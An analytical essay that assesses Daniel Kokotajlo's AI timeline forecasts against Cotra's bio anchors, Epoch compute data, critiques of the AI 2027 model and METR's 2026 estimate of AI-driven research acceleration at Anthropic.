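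- Skunkworks is engineering software that spends a million times more computation on its simulations, to make them more detailed, and automatically tries out variations on each design.
- Neuromorph is a simulation of a scanned brain with the missing details filled in at random, followed by a search through billions of variants for one that works.

Kokotajlo's figures are rough. Training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each piece of training data. GPT-7 has 10^17 parameters and 10^17 data points, so training it takes 6 × 10^17 × 10^17 = 6 × 10^34 FLOP. Kokotajlo puts this at 10^34, a tenth of the budget, but it is well over half. The evolutionary search then adds 50,000 generations of 50,000 organisations, each making 100 million calls to the model. A commenter pointed out that running a model takes only 2 FLOP per parameter, which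 lowers the total for the search to 5 × 10^34 FLOP, but that this allows only one word or word-fragment per call. At a hundred per call, the search alone would take fifty times the whole budget. Kokotajlo could shrink the search, since his argument doesn't depend on 50,000 generations, but he doesn't show how many would be enough.

Crystal Nights has a similar gap. Cotra estimated that repeating evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature. Kokotajlo lists ways to reduce the computation, such as starting with large-brained land animals and breeding directly for intelligence, but he can roughly quantify only one of them.

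### From 99% to 80%

Kokotajlo initially put the probability that at least one project would produce transformative AI at 99%, because he could not think of a remotely plausible way for all of them to fail. He thought this was obviously overconfident and lowered it to 90% to allow for unknown unknowns and other people's judgment. In a poll attached to the post, readers mostly agreed with him, which surprised him, but people who choose to answer such a poll are not a representative sample. He then talked to people who gave lower answers and began to list ways 12 OOMs might not be enough. For example, the steady gains from making language models larger could level off, which would probably make Amp(GPT-7) fail and perhaps OmegaStar too. By April 2021 he had lowered his estimate to 80%.

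Cotra's distribution puts about 50% of its probability below 10^35 FLOP, which is roughly its median. To see how a higher probability would change the date, Kokotajlo kept the shape of her distribution below 10^35 and scaled that part up until it held 80% of the probability. This multiplies every probability in that part by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the new median is the point that originally had about 31% (0.5 / 1.6) of the probability before it. In Cotra's forecast that point comes shortly after 2040, so the median moves about ten years earlier. Kokotajlo thought even this was too cautious, because the scaled distribution drops suddenly at 10^35, and a more natural one would fall off gradually and put more probability at lower values.

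The arithmetic is sound, but its result is only as justified as the confidence one starts with. The blogger nostalgebraist challenged that confidence, liking the question but not the answers. Forecasters usually imagine an AI and ask how much computation it would need. Asking instead what people could do with a given amount of computation reveals easier routes that forecasters would otherwise miss. But nostalgebraist argued that the five examples describe what goes into each project and leave the reader to supply the results. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to saying that more computation would be useful for engineering simulations. Researchers could already have run a small version of Amp on GPT-3, with about 1,600 generations instead of 50,000, and the example doesn't explain what 1,600 would be too few to achieve.

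Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued much more for the results, for instance from the way language models improve with size. He said he mainly lacked time, but was also reluctant to make a persuasive public case for particular AGI designs. He thought the post's main contribution was to isolate the disagreement that matters most for timelines, and he invited critics to explain why each design would fail. That is a reasonable way to start a debate, but it does not support 99%. He describes himself as a philosopher, not an AI scientist, and his failure to imagine an obstacle is weak evidence that there is none.

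Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the kind of objection Kokotajlo had asked for. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. At Neuromorph's figure of 1.2 million FLOP per second for each neuron, simulating one worm for a day takes about 3 × 10^13 FLOP. Simulating a hundred generations of a hundred worms takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost about $3 at 2021 prices. Shah asked why, if the method works, nobody had produced a convincing worm.

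Kokotajlo answered that Neuromorph only has to find something useful and need not copy any particular brain. He also argued that worms are harder per neuron, because a worm's genes can specify each of its few neurons individually. Human genes cannot do that for billions of neurons, so human brains must rely more on general rules and learning. Shah replied that a worm a hundred times harder would still cost only $300. He expected a real Neuromorph project to get stuck on everything the description leaves out, such as how to wire the neurons together and connect them to inputs, and to use up its budget searching through all the possibilities. Kokotajlo conceded that he did not know the research on worms well enough to say more. He ranked Neuromorph as the least promising of the five projects, though still more likely than not to succeed. Shah's objection suggests that even this estimate is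 too optimistic, but it does not apply to OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), the two projects that scale up systems already known to work.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked what this implied for dates. On the long-run hardware trend, available computation grows by about 8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in fifty years, so another 12 would take about 75 years. Kokotajlo replied that he had asked how much computation is enough, and that how fast people get there is a separate question. He mostly followed Cotra on speed, combining falling prices with rising budgets, but he thought spending could grow faster than she expected and might reach a trillion dollars by 2030. He also put much of his probability on fewer than 12 OOMs being enough. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if 6 OOMs were enough, and thought it probable if 8 were enough.

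### What happened to the numbers

Demski's 75 years is the easiest part of the dispute to settle, and Kokotajlo was right that spending would make the difference. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1,600 times GPT-3's 3 × 10^23, or just over 3 OOMs in five years, whereas the old hardware trend would have given less than one.

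Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Runs cannot keep getting longer, so growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips. In *Frontier training compute* (August 2026), Poleg still found exponential growth in Epoch's data, with no sign of a slowdown, though estimates for recent models are uncertain.

Cotra's method has held up better than her predicted date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) credits her with nearly predicting the boom in data centres but finds that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He draws on John Crox's report card, which compares Epoch's figures with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. The table shows yearly growth factors. The first figure for computation and the last row can be calculated from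 the other figures.

| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective computation | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Years to gain 12 OOMs at that rate | 22 | 12 |

(The 3.6 in the second column is lower than the fivefold growth in leading language models, probably because it also draws on projections for the next few years.)

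Most of the error is in the second row. Cotra warned in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered the rate, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that does not exist yet. The adjustment went the wrong way, but the rate would have been far too low even without it. Later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the 2012 benchmark had become easy.

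By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040, about where Kokotajlo's 80% would have put it. She attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation, and less to events. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI.

Kokotajlo was right that Cotra's date was too late, but Crox brings it to 2030 by changing how fast effective computation grows. Kokotajlo had wanted to change how much of it transformative AI needs, and had mostly deferred to Cotra on the rest. Keeping Cotra's 50% and getting the growth rates right would have produced a better forecast than answering 90% and keeping her growth rates.

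Kokotajlo's actual question, whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the methods of 2020, is still open. Five years of algorithmic gains, at a factor of 3.0 a year, multiply Grok 4's training computation by about 240, making it equivalent to roughly 10^29 FLOP in 2020, or about half of the 12 OOMs. Companies already sell AI agents that use tools, write notes to themselves and hand out work to copies, much as Amp(GPT-7) does, with less than a hundred-millionth of the training computation he gave it. This partly answers nostalgebraist, because the design does produce results, and it supports the lower part of the distribution. It does not show that scaling up the 2020 versions would have been enough, since today's agents also depend on methods developed later.

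The evidence for Cotra's 50% has weakened too. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on a criticism by a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had assumed that 2020's algorithms were about 2.5 OOMs less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they reveal little about the algorithms of 2020. At the growth rates in Epoch's column, effective computation will pass 10^35 FLOP in the early 2030s. If transformative AI arrives well before then, that will support Kokotajlo's side of the argument, though critics could still say that some of the new methods achieved what no amount of extra computation would have.

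## AI 2027 and the models that followed it

A forecast based on training computation gives a date but little that anyone can check before then. Kokotajlo's scenarios contain many smaller predictions that can be checked sooner. For "What 2026 Looks Like," written in 2021, he described 2022, then described 2023 on the assumption that he was right about 2022, and continued this way to 2026. AI 2027, which he and four co-authors published in April 2025, does the same in more detail. Its AI agents start as unreliable assistants and take over more and more of the coding at AI companies during 2026. In 2027 they automate all of it and then become superintelligent.

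### Checking a scenario against events

After writing the scenario, Kokotajlo waits and then checks whether events are following the path it described. If they are, he estimates how fast they are moving along it and adjusts the remaining dates. If they have taken a different path, adjusting the dates won't correct the forecast. The 2021 essay was wrong in this way about AI propaganda, which has been less effective than he feared.

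Scenarios that follow the likeliest outcome at each step tend to move too quickly. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year. If the writer picks the likeliest outcome every time, the story spans 30 months. But the chance of avoiding every delay is only 11%, and the average total is 48 months.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew that the AI 2027 scenario was on the fast side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team expected later dates.

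In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August, with more data, the team put the pace at 70–90%.

AI 2027 clearly missed on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.

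The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures. Even those look too high for how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to the second half of the scenario. They estimated that this speedup was at 17% of the predicted level, mainly because they had come to think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed.

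AI 2027 puts the start of its takeoff 21 months after publication and the end 33 months after. At 65% of that pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The weak point of the rescaling is its assumption that one multiplier fits the whole scenario. Benchmark scores from 2025 provide little evidence of how much AI progress will speed up further AI research in a stage that hasn't begun.

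### The timelines model and titotal's critique

AI 2027 came with a quantitative model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder of the later models. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The time horizon is the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured in human working time. The modellers gave much of the weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

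In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. His strongest technical point was about this curve. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T months,

so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date, wherever it starts. Take a first doubling of five months and a target of one working month. Starting from 15 minutes, AI gets there in 31 months. Starting from one second, it takes 43. Making today's AI 900 times worse delays the result by only a year, whereas on an ordinary exponential it would cost about four. The forecast therefore came mostly from the choice of curve and hardly at all from the measurement. titotal also showed that quite different curves fit the few historical points about equally well, and that a widely shared graph showed a curve the model did not produce.

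Lifland conceded several of the problems and revised the model, but defended its assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. That is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point, but it doesn't show that this has already happened or that 10% is the right figure. Those two assumptions produced the early dates.

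The graph also mattered, because anyone who judged the forecast by it would have thought the forecast was failing. Lifland and Kokotajlo later compared METR's measurements with both the graph and the actual model. Horizons had grown at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory among the model's trajectories that match AI 2027's dates.

In December 2025 the team replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which simulates how better AI feeds back into faster research. It predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor had, mostly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo's forecast moved less. He had expected an intelligence explosion in 2028 and now expected an Automated Coder (AC) in late 2029. An AC is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would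 rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

By April he had moved his AC forecast to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the changes. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, because newly tested models had continued a fast trend. He also cut the horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, the second change alone makes the AC arrive about six months earlier. That change rests on an intuition about one model, but a reader who doesn't share it can restore the three-year requirement.

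### A date from three numbers

The time horizon was still hard to use as a measure, because nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They had a clearer idea of what uplift an AC would provide, and the exact shape of the curve mattered less.

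Their simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. The subtraction is there because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The waiting time is then

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives a ratio of 19 / 1, or log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes one number at a time.

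| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Where the number comes from | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | His medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4x | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | METR's study of developers, high figure | 33 | May 2029 |
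| Present uplift of 1.04x | The same study, low figure | 44 | April 2030 |
| 32x needed for an AC | Median of the full AI Futures Model | 25 | September 2028 |

Present uplift is supposed to be the measurable input, yet varying it moves the date by two and a half years. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate uplift. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment between the two, informed by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work in general.

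In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months, or about every 3.5 months after correcting for one unusually strong model, Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose opinions he respects, thought growth was slower. This moved the simple model's date six months later. Readers can see how much he deferred to them and remove the adjustment.

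In the full model, AI automates a growing share of coding tasks and speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so the doubling time shrinks as the AC approaches. The authors can set the level of capability an AC requires in three ways: from uplift, from time horizons, or from revenue. For revenue, they relate the leading AI company's sales to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Sales have grown tenfold for every 15 points. The authors extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an AC would earn. Sales follow the technology more closely than world output does, but they also depend on profit margins and on how much computing power the company reserves for customers, and the method accounts for neither.

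With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He also moved the result one month earlier, because the AI 2027 scenario at 75% speed would reach an AC in mid-2027. His final median was November 2027, with an 80% range from January 2027 to April 2030.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker support than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all of them and they all feed into the same model of how research speeds up. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but admitted they might have leaned toward their existing views. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland adds time for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same in 2025, when the earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he said 2030. He thinks his date now looks better than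 the model's.

### METR's estimate and the November forecast

Less than three months later, evidence from inside Anthropic superseded these dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks in which a small team studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The main public evidence is the company's own version of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times the old pace would not have surprised it. It had no decisive evidence for attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

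Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4x. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how much it should reassure them about the rest.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. If the total acceleration is 1.4x, the same calculation gives 1.3x. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x this year. How surprising the 1.7x estimate is therefore depends largely on which of METR's figures one starts from.

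A speedup of 1.7x in overall progress requires a much larger one in the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

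pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computation).

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported speedups of up to 12 times.

Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. In response, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. They now forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. The median date in these futures was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2x speedup in May moved the median later, because that implies slower growth in between.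 Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Filtering a model in this way is ordinary Bayesian reasoning if the model and the measurement are sound, but both become suspect when an observation lands where the model put less than 4% of its probability. The authors looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no firm conclusion. Most of their simple extrapolations don't depend on the model, so the February date matters less than the general agreement on 2027 or 2028. But the uncertainty in METR's figure affects several of those extrapolations, and filtering on 1.7x treats a rough estimate as precise.

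In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings but then changed his mind. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the main cause, but not faster growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments. In one of Greenblatt's models, doubling that computation relative to trend speeds up progress by 1.24x with no further help from AI.

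Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. He calculates that if AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up its best models. OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers, and the median answer was 40% of headcount, which by his calculation implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. That comparison is too harsh, because OpenAI asked what people would sacrifice to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which was already helping them. His point about experiments is harder to answer, because Cotra's square applies only if experimental computation stayed on trend.

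His other main objection concerns the step after an SAR. METR studied the automation of AI research, but people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often think the obstacle is gathering data in other fields, and the report contains no evidence on that. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise updates strongly toward early automation of AI research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, which requires the feedback loop to keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of computing power.

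Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google count against the 2025 scenario in particular. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in AI 2027 are more than 110 times those either company observes in its own work. Naam has little data from Anthropic, so his evidence and METR's could both be right, but about different companies. Mowshowitz is close to Kokotajlo's position but doesn't fully share it, and puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

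### The dates beside other people's

Kokotajlo's medians refer to different milestones, so the years alone can mislead.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
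| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The August and November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development, a condition the team had previously left unclear. Still, his date for an AC moved about two years earlier between January and August. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but a reader in January who planned around late 2029 would have had good reason to plan for earlier years too.

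Lifland and Kokotajlo compare some of their grades with the results of the AI 2025 forecasting survey, which asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. The scenario and the survey's respondents were both too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The respondents expected a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 81%. The scenario did much better on revenue. Its figure for OpenAI's annual revenue was $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion, while the respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

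*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. At 70–90% of its predicted pace, AI 2027's "six months" would be about seven to nine. The groups answered different questions, so their results can't be ranked against AI 2027's, but AI 2027 overestimated progress by a moderate amount, while most forecasters underestimated it.

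Others' timelines have since moved toward Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz describes many people revising their timelines in response to METR's report, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Since they were reacting to the same report, their forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence.
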